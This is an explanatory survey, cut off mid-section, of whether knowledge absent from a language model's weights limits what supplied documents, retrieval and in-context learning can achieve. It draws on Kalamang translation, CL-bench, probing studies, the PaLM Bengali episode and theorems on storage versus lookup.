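# Whether knowledge missing from a language model's weights limits what it can do with retrieval and in-context learning

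## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of writing to produce text piece by piece. The collection stops at some date and leaves a good deal out, so every model lacks some knowledge. Users can often fill a gap by giving the model a document. Researchers disagree about how far this works, and about whether some gaps require further training no matter what document the user supplies.

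Kalamang is a good test case because language models have not seen it in training. It is a recently documented language with "virtually no web presence", as *Cartridges* (2025) describes it. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to translate English sentences into Kalamang. Given only the request, the model scored 11.0 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a reference. When the researchers added a 500-page grammar of Kalamang to the prompt, about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the same model scored 34.4 without retraining. The improvement could be read as evidence that a long prompt can make up for missing knowledge, although 34.4 is still far below 100.

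### Weights, context and the ways to add knowledge

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input into output. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gives a similar definition. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can draw on from its weights alone, with no helpful material in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights through further training, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of worked examples.

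The context is all the text a model can read while it produces an answer. It includes the user's request, any documents that come with it and whatever the model has written so far. GPT-3's context could hold 2,048 tokens, and the Kalamang grammar is dozens of times longer than that. Gemini 1.5 Flash's context can hold a million tokens.

In-context learning is improvement on a task that comes from material in the context, without any change to the weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by giving GPT-3 between 10 and 100 solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved one. With longer contexts, people now supply hundreds or thousands of examples, which is called many-shot prompting.

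Solved examples can improve a model's answers without supplying any of the missing knowledge, so a gain from context does not prove that the context taught the model anything. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% after one example and 71.2% after several. These were closed-book tests, meaning that the model had no documents, no search and no examples containing the answer. The gain of about seven points therefore presumably came from knowledge that was already in the weights but that the instruction alone had failed to bring out.

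Retrieval means searching a store of documents while the model is in use and putting the results into its context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) used Wikipedia as the store, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. One network turned the question and each passage into lists of numbers, a search picked the five or ten passages whose numbers best matched the question's, and a second network wrote an answer with those passages in its context. Tool use is a broader category, in which the model writes a command, such as a search query or a short program, other software runs it, and the result goes into the context.

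The question is about what the model can do, so its tools must not do the task for it. If the model could call software that translates Kalamang, its score would reflect the software's ability instead of its own. A search engine over a grammar book is allowed because the model still has to do the translating.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim under test is that knowledge missing from a model's weights limits what the model can do, whatever it is given to read. Let W be the weights, and let S be the documents, rules or examples supplied while the model is in use. Let b be the budget, which covers the tokens the model may read and write, the searches it may run and the time it may take. For a given kind of task and scoring method, A(W, S, b) is the model's average score over questions of that kind. If ∅ means no supplied material, the Kalamang results were A(W, ∅, b) = 11.0 and A(W,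 grammar, b′) = 34.4, where b′ had to be large enough for the model to read the grammar book.

Suppose the model misses a target score t because its weights lack some body of knowledge K. People who say that the weights impose a limit may mean any of three things.

An *absolute ceiling* means that A(W, S, b) < t for every S and every b, so no text of any length can bring this model to the target.

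*Dependence on supply* means that some S reaches t, but only an S that contains K. S may contain K without stating it, as a set of translated sentences may contain a rule of grammar.

A *cost ceiling* means that some S reaches t, but only with a budget larger than anyone would use.

Dependence on supply and a cost ceiling can both be true at once, but an absolute ceiling rules out both. It is also possible that there is no limit, and the model reaches t with S empty once it has a larger budget. A model doesn't need to have stored a formula that it can derive, but it can't work out a stranger's date of birth however long it thinks.

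The wording in *SIA* (2026) comes close to describing an absolute ceiling. The paper compares changes to a model's weights with changes to the scaffold, the software and instructions around the model, and claims that weight updates encode patterns "that no scaffold edit reaches". In one example, the task was to clean up noisy count data. After a first round of weight updates, the model began rounding its estimates to non-negative whole numbers, a step that had not come up under any version of the scaffold. But anyone who knew this step could have described it in one sentence in the prompt. The result covers only the scaffolds that the search happened to find, while an absolute ceiling is a claim about every possible S.

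CL-bench is the clearest case of models depending on supplied information. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built its 1,899 tasks around invented legal systems, altered facts and obscure manuals. A model solved under 1% of the tasks without the accompanying documents. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% with them, so the documents were necessary but far from sufficient.

A cost ceiling has the most careful statement of the three, a conditional theorem by Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They imagine a subject with k basic concepts and a rule for combining any two of them. A model with frozen weights has a store of n solved combinations. It answers those correctly, and on combinations outside the store it is right at most a fraction α of the time, however many examples it sees. To reach an overall score t above α it then needs

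n ≥ (t − α) / (1 − α) × k(k − 1)/2

stored combinations. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, so a model that gets half of the unseen pairs right needs at least 3,960 of them in the store to score 90%. A suitable learner that trains on the examples needs a number that depends on how complex the combining rule is, and for a simple rule that can be far smaller. Note that the frozen model does get there in the end, by storing nearly everything. And the bound lapses if the model can reach the target from its context, for instance because somebody states the rule outright, which Xu and colleagues accept. So even this strong-sounding result is about price, and it holds only where α stays low.

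They also make a separate point that is easy to confuse with a ceiling. A model that keeps notes but never retrains starts every session with the same weights, so without the notes it is no better than on its first day. This is true more or less by definition, but it concerns A(W, ∅, b) and puts no limit on A(W, S, b).

The absolute reading rests on a theory that in-context learning activates what a model already knows. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way to "activate the knowledge learned in pre-training", and Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that, under their assumptions, it is more about identifying a task than learning one. If in-context learning did nothing but activate knowledge, supplied material could only point to what the weights already held. Brown and colleagues deliberately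 left this question open when they introduced their terms. Kalamang vocabulary is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a word that was never in the weights cannot be activated. A defender can reply that the model already had the skill of translating with a dictionary and that the words are only input. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the absolute limit for facts and keeps it only for skills. Evidence about one will not settle the other.

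### What a low score can and cannot establish

Some weights impose an absolute ceiling. A model with random weights could not translate Kalamang whatever book was in its prompt, and small models can come close to this in practice. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models a passage containing the answer to questions they had failed on their own. A model with 360 million weights then got none of them right, and one with 7 billion got 14.6%. The exact figures deserve caution because this is a single-author study of compressed models under strict marking (looser marking raises the 14.6% to about 21%). Such models lack general competence, which includes reading, following rules, inferring patterns and checking work. The interesting question is about models that have general competence but lack K.

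A single S that reaches t refutes an absolute ceiling, but a failure with one S does not establish a ceiling, because another S might succeed. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which relevant information can fail to help: the model cannot access it, a summary distorts it, the selection step leaves it out, or the model has it in context but does not use it. Only the last is mainly about the weights, and even that depends partly on how the material is laid out. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports one such failure, in which models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training.

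To make comparisons clearer, Qiu proposes treating training, computation at inference and the supply of context as separate factors, and varying one while holding the other two fixed. In the notation above, b covers the last two. Many published gains from retrieval come from studies that changed more than one factor. Lewis and colleagues, for example, trained their answer generator together with part of the search system, so W changed along with S, and their results cannot show what retrieval would have done for the original weights.

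### Why the material must come before the questions

Under all three readings, the limit disappears if whoever writes S is allowed to see the question first. If the question is how to say "the dog ate the fish" in Kalamang, S can consist of the Kalamang sentence, and any model that can copy will get full marks. We would learn nothing about the model from that score except that it can copy.

A prompt can be built from the answer without openly containing it. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) treats prompts as control inputs and searches for short ones that steer a model to a chosen output. When the search could use the target, prompts of ten tokens or fewer produced the correct next token of a Wikipedia passage over 97% of the time. This result shows what a prompter who already knows the answer can make a model output. Only the claim that one prompt works for every question bears on a ceiling,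 and it is much stronger than the claim that every question has some prompt that works.

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have long used the same safeguard. They sometimes give a computer an "advice string", extra input that may depend on the length of the problem but on nothing else about it. Without that condition, a single bit of advice could answer any yes-or-no question.

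So S is fixed before the questions are asked. Retrieval is compatible with this as long as the store is complete before the test. The system may then choose passages based on the question, because it has to choose them without knowing the answer.

One remaining loophole is that S could list the answers to every question that might come up. This is legitimate for capital cities, which an almanac lists in the same way, and it is why isolated facts are the most favourable case for supplied material. It fails for translation because there is no limit to the sentences someone might ask about, so S has to contain something that carries over to new ones. The pairs of concepts in Xu and colleagues' theorem fall in between, since a full list exists but grows with the square of the number of concepts. The budget b is meant to exclude such lists.

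CL-bench follows the required order, since its experts wrote the documents before the tasks. However, they designed the tasks so that the documents would contain everything needed to solve them. A person with a real problem can't be sure of having the right documents, so the benchmark measures how well models use the right material, but not how well they find it.

### What depends on the answer

An evaluator who tests a fixed model before release observes A(W, S, b) only for the few S they thought to try. If missing knowledge imposes an absolute ceiling, a low score would bound what anyone could later get out of the model, but if the limit depends on supply, the bound lasts only while the missing documents are hard to obtain. Developers who leave a dangerous subject out of the training data face the same uncertainty, since they may have removed a capability or only made it depend on access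 to a textbook. The question also matters commercially, because if search can replace stored knowledge, a small model might do the work of a large one more cheaply. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion weights to study this substitution. Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most in the smaller models, but the larger models gained more accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

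## What it means for knowledge to be in a model's weights

To test whether missing knowledge limits a model, a researcher first has to show that the knowledge is missing. This is hard because the weights are billions of numbers, with no index in which to look up, say, the Kalamang language. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, and four kinds of evidence lead to four definitions of what it takes for a fact to be in the weights.

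- *Exposure*: the fact was in the training data.
- *Behaviour*: the model answers a question about the fact correctly closed-book.
- *Representation*: something computed from the model's internal states ranks the right answer first.
- *Information*: the weights reduce the number of bits that it takes to specify the answer. A bit is the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer.

All four agree about the capital of France. They come apart for less famous facts, and each of them breaks down somewhere.

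### Exposure

Outsiders can rarely check what a language model was exposed to in training because most developers keep their training data private, but the training data for the OLMo 2 family of models is public. Ye, Kim and colleagues (*LUMOS*, 2026) searched it for the names of entities and academic concepts, and separated very frequent names from those that occur exactly once. They then had another language model write multiple-choice questions from passages containing the names.

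The OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about frequent names, but only 53.6% of those about names that occur once. Guessing among four options would give 25%. If the model answered correctly whenever it had the fact in its weights and otherwise picked an option at random, 53.6% would mean that it had about 38% of the once-only facts. The 32-billion-weight model scored 68.2%, so on the same assumption it had about 58% of them. By the exposure definition, both models have all of these facts in their weights, but clearly neither does, and exposure can't explain why the larger one has more of them.

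Exposure isn't necessary either, since a model can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a search for exact names also misses facts that the collection states in other words. Exposure is more useful for ruling knowledge out, because a model can't have read about an event that happened after its training data ended.

### Behaviour

Most claims about what models know rest on closed-book tests, but a model can sometimes choose the right answer without knowing it. Ye and colleagues collected questions about events after 25 March 2025, the cutoff they set for OLMo 2. To remove anything the models might have known in advance, they first asked each of three models every question eleven times without options, and kept only the questions that no model ever got right. When the models then got these questions with four options, the smallest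 scored about 33% and the largest about 44%. The largest model had never read about the events, yet it scored well above the 25% expected by chance. Presumably it could rule out some of the wrong options on general grounds.

A wrong answer can be just as misleading, sometimes because the marking is too strict. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) asked for the material of the Washington Square Arch in New York. A model that answered "marble" got no credit because the reference answer was "Tuckahoe marble". In earlier work on legal questions, members of the same group found that one model's score rose from 7.8 to 60.1 when they accepted variant wordings.

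Their remedy is to restrict what the model can write. Software holds a list of permitted names and, at every step, blocks any token that would not continue one of them. The weights stay the same, and the model still has to choose among the names. With this restriction, the F1 score of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, rose from 32.3 to 46.0 on 19,137 general-knowledge questions. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. The 8-billion-weight version scored 33.0 with the restriction, slightly more than the 70-billion-weight version scored without it.

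Not all of this increase reflects knowledge that ordinary tests had missed. The permitted names for each question were the known answers to questions of the same kind, so a question about a singer's voice type came with a list of voice types. A short list makes lucky guesses likely, and on a harder set of questions the score for voice types rose from 0 to 45.3. El Hamdani and colleagues also tried using a single list of 3.6 million names for every question. Llama-3.1-70B then scored 35.8, keeping only 3.5 of the 13.7 points it had gained with tailored lists. The smaller model kept more of its gain, scoring 29.1 compared with 20.8 when its answers were unrestricted. The 35.8 is the safer estimate of what the larger model's weights contribute, because a tailored list gives the model some information about the answer.

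### Stored but hard to reach

Even if every answer is marked correctly, a model may answer one question about a fact and fail another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played, but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. To handle such cases, the paper splits the behavioural definition in two.

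A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one where it presumably appeared during training. The prompt is a Wikipedia excerpt, typically about 100 words, that stops just before the answer. The model either continues the sentence or answers a question, and one success is enough. A model *knows* a fact if it can answer four questions without the article. Two run in the article's direction, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, and two run in reverse. The model attempts each question eight times and must get more than half of its gradable answers right on each of the four.

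Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of them, but without intermediate reasoning, between a quarter and a third of the facts did not count as known. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. Gemma 3, a family of smaller Google models, failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion weights and 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, a larger share of their errors involved facts they had encoded but could not recall.

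The largest models also fail to recall many rare facts that they have encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. A lack of room in the weights therefore explains only a small part of this model's errors on these rare facts, though earlier researchers had mostly attributed such errors to it.

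The Oasis example is a case of the *reversal curse*. Calderon and colleagues take the term from Berglund and colleagues, who documented that models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer what B is. GPT-5 recalled fewer encoded facts in reverse, 74% compared with 82.9% in the original direction. When the same questions came with multiple-choice options, however, nine of the thirteen models did better in reverse and the other four did about equally well. This suggests that training stores the link between A and B in both directions rather than only one, and that the models have trouble producing the name. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model can often pass a multiple-choice question by elimination, as the OLMo 2 results show. Other pages may also state a Wikipedia fact in the opposite order, so these models may have seen it in both directions.

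A model can recall many of these facts if it writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking. In models trained to reason this way, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models encoded but did not directly know, compared with under 20% of the facts they did not encode. The facts don't need to be worked out, so thinking seems mainly to help a model recall what it has stored. Answers also became more consistent with thinking, which counts against the explanation that thinking produces more varied answers, one of which happens to be right.

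The comparison is slightly less clean than it looks from the numbers. A model that fails one question in four counts as not knowing the fact, so it may already have been close to passing on many of the encoded facts. It was presumably further from passing on the facts it couldn't complete when given the article. Calderon and colleagues also accept that inference from related facts would produce some of the same pattern, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack related ones.

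These results complicate measurements of the benefit of retrieval, because when a large model fails a closed-book question and then answers it correctly with a document, the document may have helped it recall a fact already in its weights instead of supplying a new one. The encoding test also supplies text, a hundred words of Wikipedia that leave out the answer, so its figure of 95–98% does not measure A(W, ∅, b), the score with nothing supplied.

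### Representation

A model's answers may also understate what its internal states contain. These states are long lists of numbers that the model computes from its weights and the text in front of it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a formal definition that covers both answers and internal states. Take a question and all of its plausible answers, and form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. A scoring method then assigns a number to each answer. The degree of knowledge is

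K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs),

averaged over the ways of wording the question. Perfect knowledge means K = 1. There is no such thing as K in general, only K for a particular scoring method.

External methods can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. For example, one uses the probability that the model writes the answer, and another shows the model the answer and uses the probability that it replies "True". Internal methods can also use the model's internal states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

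Gekhman and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess and have one right answer. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, and another language model marked them. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer never appeared, the researchers added it to the candidates by hand. The internal method was a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer is correct from a weighted sum of the numbers in one internal state. They trained the probe on separate questions so that it could not learn the test facts.

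The probe gave a higher K than any external method in all twelve combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For example, the methods disagreed when Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of replying "True" | Probe score |
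|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks the correct one higher in only three pairs, and the model would reply "BMW". The probe ranks the correct one higher in all eight, which counts as perfect knowledge. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, which means it was rated more likely wrong than right, and "Volvo" scored 0.080 against 0.065 for "BMW Group". K depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have perfect knowledge in this sense even when the scores show considerable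 doubt.

The most surprising result is that the probe sometimes ranked the correct answer first even when the model never wrote it. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the reference answer to these samples, and the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. The figure is 7.2% if the model must also give the reference answer a probability below 1%. The probe might have detected something other than correctness, such as how typical an answer is of the model's own writing, but that seems unlikely to explain this result. Its positive training examples were answers the model had itself preferred, so if anything it should have learned to give a lower rank to answers the model never writes.

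Only part of this knowledge is useful in practice. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, and would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. A user who doesn't know the answer can't add it, so this method can't achieve most of the potential gain. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might get a model to state knowledge that seems accessible only through its internal states. That is plausible, but they did not run their test on the facts these probes found.

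Ye and colleagues also trained probes on OLMo 2. For names that occur once in the training collection, the 7-billion-weight model had a probe score of 84.3% and an accuracy of 53.6%. They interpret this as knowledge that the model stores but can't express. The two percentages measure different things, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly. It is safer to compare probe scores on different questions. The same kind of probe scored 61–64% on events after the cutoff, where there was no fact to store, so some of the 84.3% must reflect something less specific than a memory of the fact.

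The choice of probe also affects whether a single mention in training appears to be as good as a great many. The simple probe did about equally well on frequent names (82.3%) and on names that occur once. A different method of predicting correctness from the internal states scored much lower on names that occur once (75.7%) than on frequent names (90.8%).

This definition fails if the probe can be arbitrarily complex. The model's internal states carry the text of the question, so a complex enough probe could recover the question and look up the answer in an encyclopaedia built into the probe. It would rank every answer correctly even if the model's weights were random. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this by using a very simple probe and keeping the test facts out of its training data. These precautions are sensible, but a simple probe can also miss what a better one would find, and the definition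 doesn't specify how simple the probe must be.

### Information

The information definition replaces the yes-or-no question with an amount. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, and an ignorant guesser considers them all equally likely. Specifying the right one takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10, because ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can narrow 1,000 options down to one. Now suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/8. Specifying the answer to someone who has the model's probabilities takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The weights therefore hold about

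10 − 3 = 7 bits

about the answer. The model may still answer wrongly every time. If it gives some other answer a probability of 1/4 and always writes its favourite, a closed-book test will record complete ignorance.

On the Volvo question, the model gave "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, which leaves 6.4 bits to specify. If there were 1,000 candidate manufacturers, a uniform guess would leave about 10 bits, so the weights would hold about 3.6 bits in favour of Volvo, even though the model was very unlikely to write it. The amount the weights hold can also be negative. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one in a million leaves 20 bits to specify, 10 more than the uniform guess, so it is misinformed rather than uninformed. Closed-book accuracy doesn't distinguish misinformed models from uninformed ones.

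Counting bits shows how much the supplied material has to add to what is in the weights. If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, a perfectly efficient hint needs 3 bits instead of 10. Real documents are far longer than this and the model has to understand them, so these figures are a poor guide to prompt length. But they show that a document only has to supply the part of a fact that the weights lack, which may be just enough to tell Volvo from BMW.

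A weakness of this definition is that the number depends on the choice of ignorant guesser. If a guesser who knows only how common each answer is gives the right answer a probability of 1/50, that guesser needs 5.6 bits and the weights add only 2.6. Similarly, a model that has never seen a particular Spanish woman mentioned can still predict that her husband probably has a Spanish name. The model holds several bits about her marriage when compared with a guesser who treats all names alike, but none when compared with one who knows which names are common in Spain.

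It also matters who reads the weights. Suppose a developer hid an encrypted copy of the Kalamang grammar in them. A reader with unlimited computing power could try every key and would then need no further bits to specify any sentence in the book. Anyone else would get nothing from it. A definition for practical purposes has to count only *usable information*, the information that a reader with limited computing power can extract. Let V be the set of permitted readers. Then

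usable information = (average bits the best reader in V needs without the weights) − (average bits the best reader in V needs with them).

In classical information theory, processing a message can never add information about its source. It can, however, increase usable information, as when decrypting a text lets the same limited reader get more out of it. This helps explain the thinking results. The weights were the same with and without thinking, but a model that can write 10,000 tokens before answering can extract more from them than one that must answer at once.

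On this view, several of the earlier tests differ mainly in the reader they allow. A closed-book test without thinking allows only the model's immediate answer, a thinking test allows a longer computation, and Gekhman and colleagues' test allows a simple classifier on the internal states. Their results can differ and all be correct for the same weights. For a claim about what a model can do, the relevant reader is the model itself within the budget b, because a fact that only a classifier can extract doesn't help the person using the model.

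### The model that was said to have taught itself Bengali

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* showed a Google language model that answered questions in Bengali. According to BuzzFeed News, the correspondent, Scott Pelley, claimed that the model had not been trained to know the language and had "adapted on its own". Quartz quotes James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, as saying that after a small amount of prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali". If this had been right, the model would have overcome a gap in its weights with almost no supplied material.

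The model, PaLM, had Bengali in its training data. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed to Google's paper on PaLM, which gives the share of Bengali as 0.026%. In a collection of 100 billion words, that would be 26 million words. A Google spokesperson then told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM wasn't trained on Bengali. Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions. The year before, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had similarly said on stage that PaLM had never been trained on Bengali sentences paired with English ones.

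The claim that PaLM had never seen Bengali is false under the exposure definition. The narrower claim that it had never seen translations might be true, but outsiders could not check it. A collection that large can easily include unlabelled bilingual pages. AIwire (2023) reports Mitchell's complaint that Google was choosing to remain ignorant of the full scope of its training data.

The evidence about the model's behaviour was no stronger. Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. A few good answers on television show that the model has some ability in Bengali, but they don't show how much.

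Even without access to the training data, one could have doubted that PaLM learned Bengali from its prompt, because a few sentences can't contain the language's vocabulary. If the model correctly translated words that were not in the prompt and that it could not have guessed from the rest of the sentence or from related languages, it got them from its weights. A direct test would have been to measure how much probability PaLM gave, before any prompting, to ordinary Bengali sentences it had not seen.

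A claim that a model learned a language from its prompt should be checked in the same way, by repeating the test without the language material in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues did this for Kalamang, so their results show how much the grammar book improved the score. The low score without the book may not reflect any knowledge of Kalamang, since a translation can match short runs of letters in the reference by chance. The check is needed even when a language is rare, because a model may already know it. Earlier studies had found general language models well behind specialised translation systems on languages with little available text, but *From LLM to NMT* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus beat strong baselines such as Google Translate on 25% of the language pairs tested when translating into English.

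In 2023 Mitchell wrote that it is not possible "to speak well-formed languages that you've never had access to". Her testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee has a section headed "The ability to speak human languages does not magically emerge" (Mitchell, 2024). Kalamang would be a counterexample to the 2023 statement only if "access" had to come during training and did not include a grammar book in the prompt.

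### Knowledge that a model could derive

Suppose Google's narrower claim were true, and PaLM had read Bengali and English separately but had never seen a translation. It would then have learned to match Bengali words with English ones without ever seeing them paired. Knowledge of the pairs would count as missing from the weights if we went by the training data, but as present if we went by what the model can do.

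Arithmetic is a simpler example. The equation 4,817 × 362 = 1,743,754 may well appear nowhere in a model's training data, but the model can still produce the answer by multiplying step by step. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues exclude thinking from their test of encoding. They use a separate category, inference without encoding, for facts that a model gets right only by thinking and does not appear to store. They consider these answers less reliable because some are educated guesses.

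Exposure during training matters much less for problems of this kind than for facts. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems in two parts, only one of which was in OLMo 2's training data. Ye and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 trained by reinforcement learning. On the first attempt, it solved 80.2% of the problems it had seen and 74.3% of those it hadn't. At 32 billion weights, the figures were 90.1% and 87.6%. On the study's factual questions, the gap between seen and unseen material was 30 to 40 percentage points. The two parts of GSM8K may differ slightly in difficulty, but hardly by enough to explain the contrast.

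Counting every answer a model could derive as present in its weights has unattractive consequences, and so does counting none of them. If derivable answers always count, storing the axioms of arithmetic amounts to knowing every theorem that follows from them, including those that no mathematician has proved. Philosophers of knowledge call this logical omniscience and generally regard it as a defect in a theory. If derivable answers never count, storing the birth years of two composers does not amount to knowing which of them was older.

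For the purposes of a ceiling, an answer is missing if the model can't produce it within the budget b without supplied material. The product above may be missing for a model that must answer at once but present for one that can write out the steps, and a proof may be missing at a thousand tokens but present at a million. Whether a model knows something therefore depends heavily on the budget when the answer can be worked out, and hardly at all when it is an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's date of birth. This is one reason a study of dates and names can't show how a model will do with mathematics, or with a subject that developers removed by training it on dated or filtered text.

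### A matter of degree

The four definitions disagree, and at least two of them depend on a choice of reader. Someone could therefore object that the question of whether missing knowledge limits a model has no answer, because we can't say what follows from the absence of knowledge if we can't say whether it is absent.

A distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary, and the one between knowledge that is in the weights and knowledge that is missing has clear cases on both sides. The specific vocabulary of Kalamang, the invented legal systems of CL-bench and the outcome of an event after the training cutoff are missing, or very nearly so, under every definition. Experiments on such material can test whether supplying the knowledge makes up for its absence. Experiments on ordinary trivia or rare Wikipedia facts are harder to interpret, because a model may have seen a fact in training and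 leave it out of its first answer, yet produce it after some reasoning. The boundary of the weights is not perfectly sharp either, since developers can train a cache of internal states on a document and load it in place of a prompt.

For the cases in between, it is more sensible to ask how much of an improvement comes from the supplied knowledge. Let S₀ be the best material that does not contain the knowledge K, such as instructions, worked examples on other subjects or a familiar opening passage. The contribution of K is then

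A(W, S, b) − A(W, S₀, b),

where S contains K and b is the same on both sides. Many experiments subtract A(W, ∅, b) instead, which credits the document with everything that a reminder could have done. If a document had raised GPT-3's TriviaQA score from 64.3% to 80%, it would deserve credit for only about nine of the sixteen points, because examples without the answers were enough for the other seven.

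This difference applies to skills as well as facts, provided that there is a test to score. The definitions are harder to apply to skills. A probe can't rank a translator's skill above its rivals, because the skill isn't a single answer, and it makes little sense to ask whether the skill itself, rather than examples of it, was in the training data. Counting bits does work for a language, because one can measure how well a model predicts new sentences in it, but a model that predicts Bengali well may still translate it badly.

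The distinction between S and S₀ also changes the meaning of a strong claim in *LUMOS*, where Ye and colleagues describe the boundary between seen and unseen facts as "a structural limit that neither scaling nor prompting strategies can overcome". Their evidence is that five worked examples raised the 7-billion-weight model from 70.1% to 76.0% on web facts it had seen, but only from 33.9% to 35.7% on one set of recent events, and that step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap either. Neither strategy gives the model a report of the events. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prompting can't make a model recall what it never stored, but it does not test how the model does with the news article in the prompt.

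## How far looking up facts replaces storing them

A recent event is the simplest gap to fill, because the model lacks one fact and a news article states it. It is less obvious how much storage a model saves by looking facts up, or whether storing few facts makes it worse at using the ones it reads.

### Retrieval on one question

To answer the earlier question of what the Washington Square Arch is made of (Tuckahoe marble), a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system like Lewis and colleagues' turns the question and the stored passages into lists of numbers. The network that does this, called the encoder, is trained to produce similar lists for a question and a passage that answers it.

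The system scores each passage by multiplying its list of numbers with the question's list, number by number, and adding up the products. It keeps the passages with the highest totals. An older method, BM25, uses no neural network. It scores passages by the words they share with the question, and a rare word such as "arch" counts for more than a common one such as "made".

The model then reads the passages and writes an answer. In one version of Lewis and colleagues' system it reads them separately, and the system combines the results:

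P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage).

Suppose the best-matching passage names Tuckahoe marble and the second-best describes a different arch. If their match scores give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives "Tuckahoe marble" a probability of 0.9 after the first passage and 0.1 after the second, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Simpler systems put all the passages into the context at once.

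The weights still have to enable the model to understand the question, find the relevant sentence and copy the name of the stone, but they don't need to contain anything about the arch. The search can fail, but that is a separate problem from whether the model can use the results.

### Why storage has a limit and lookup does not

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove two theorems about storing facts in a model's weights and looking them up. (The ICLR conference lists the paper as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.) They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". A table of facts gives one value for each combination of name and attribute.

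The theorem about storage is a counting argument. Let a model have P weights of r bits each, so that its weights can take at most 2^(rP) different settings. Now take N people and m attributes, where the attributes have v₁, …, v_m possible values. There are (v₁ × … × v_m)^N possible tables. One setting of the weights gives one answer to each question, so it can reproduce only one table. If every table is to have a setting that reproduces it, there must be at least as many settings as tables. Taking logarithms gives

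P ≥ (N / r) × (log₂ v₁ + … + log₂ v_m).

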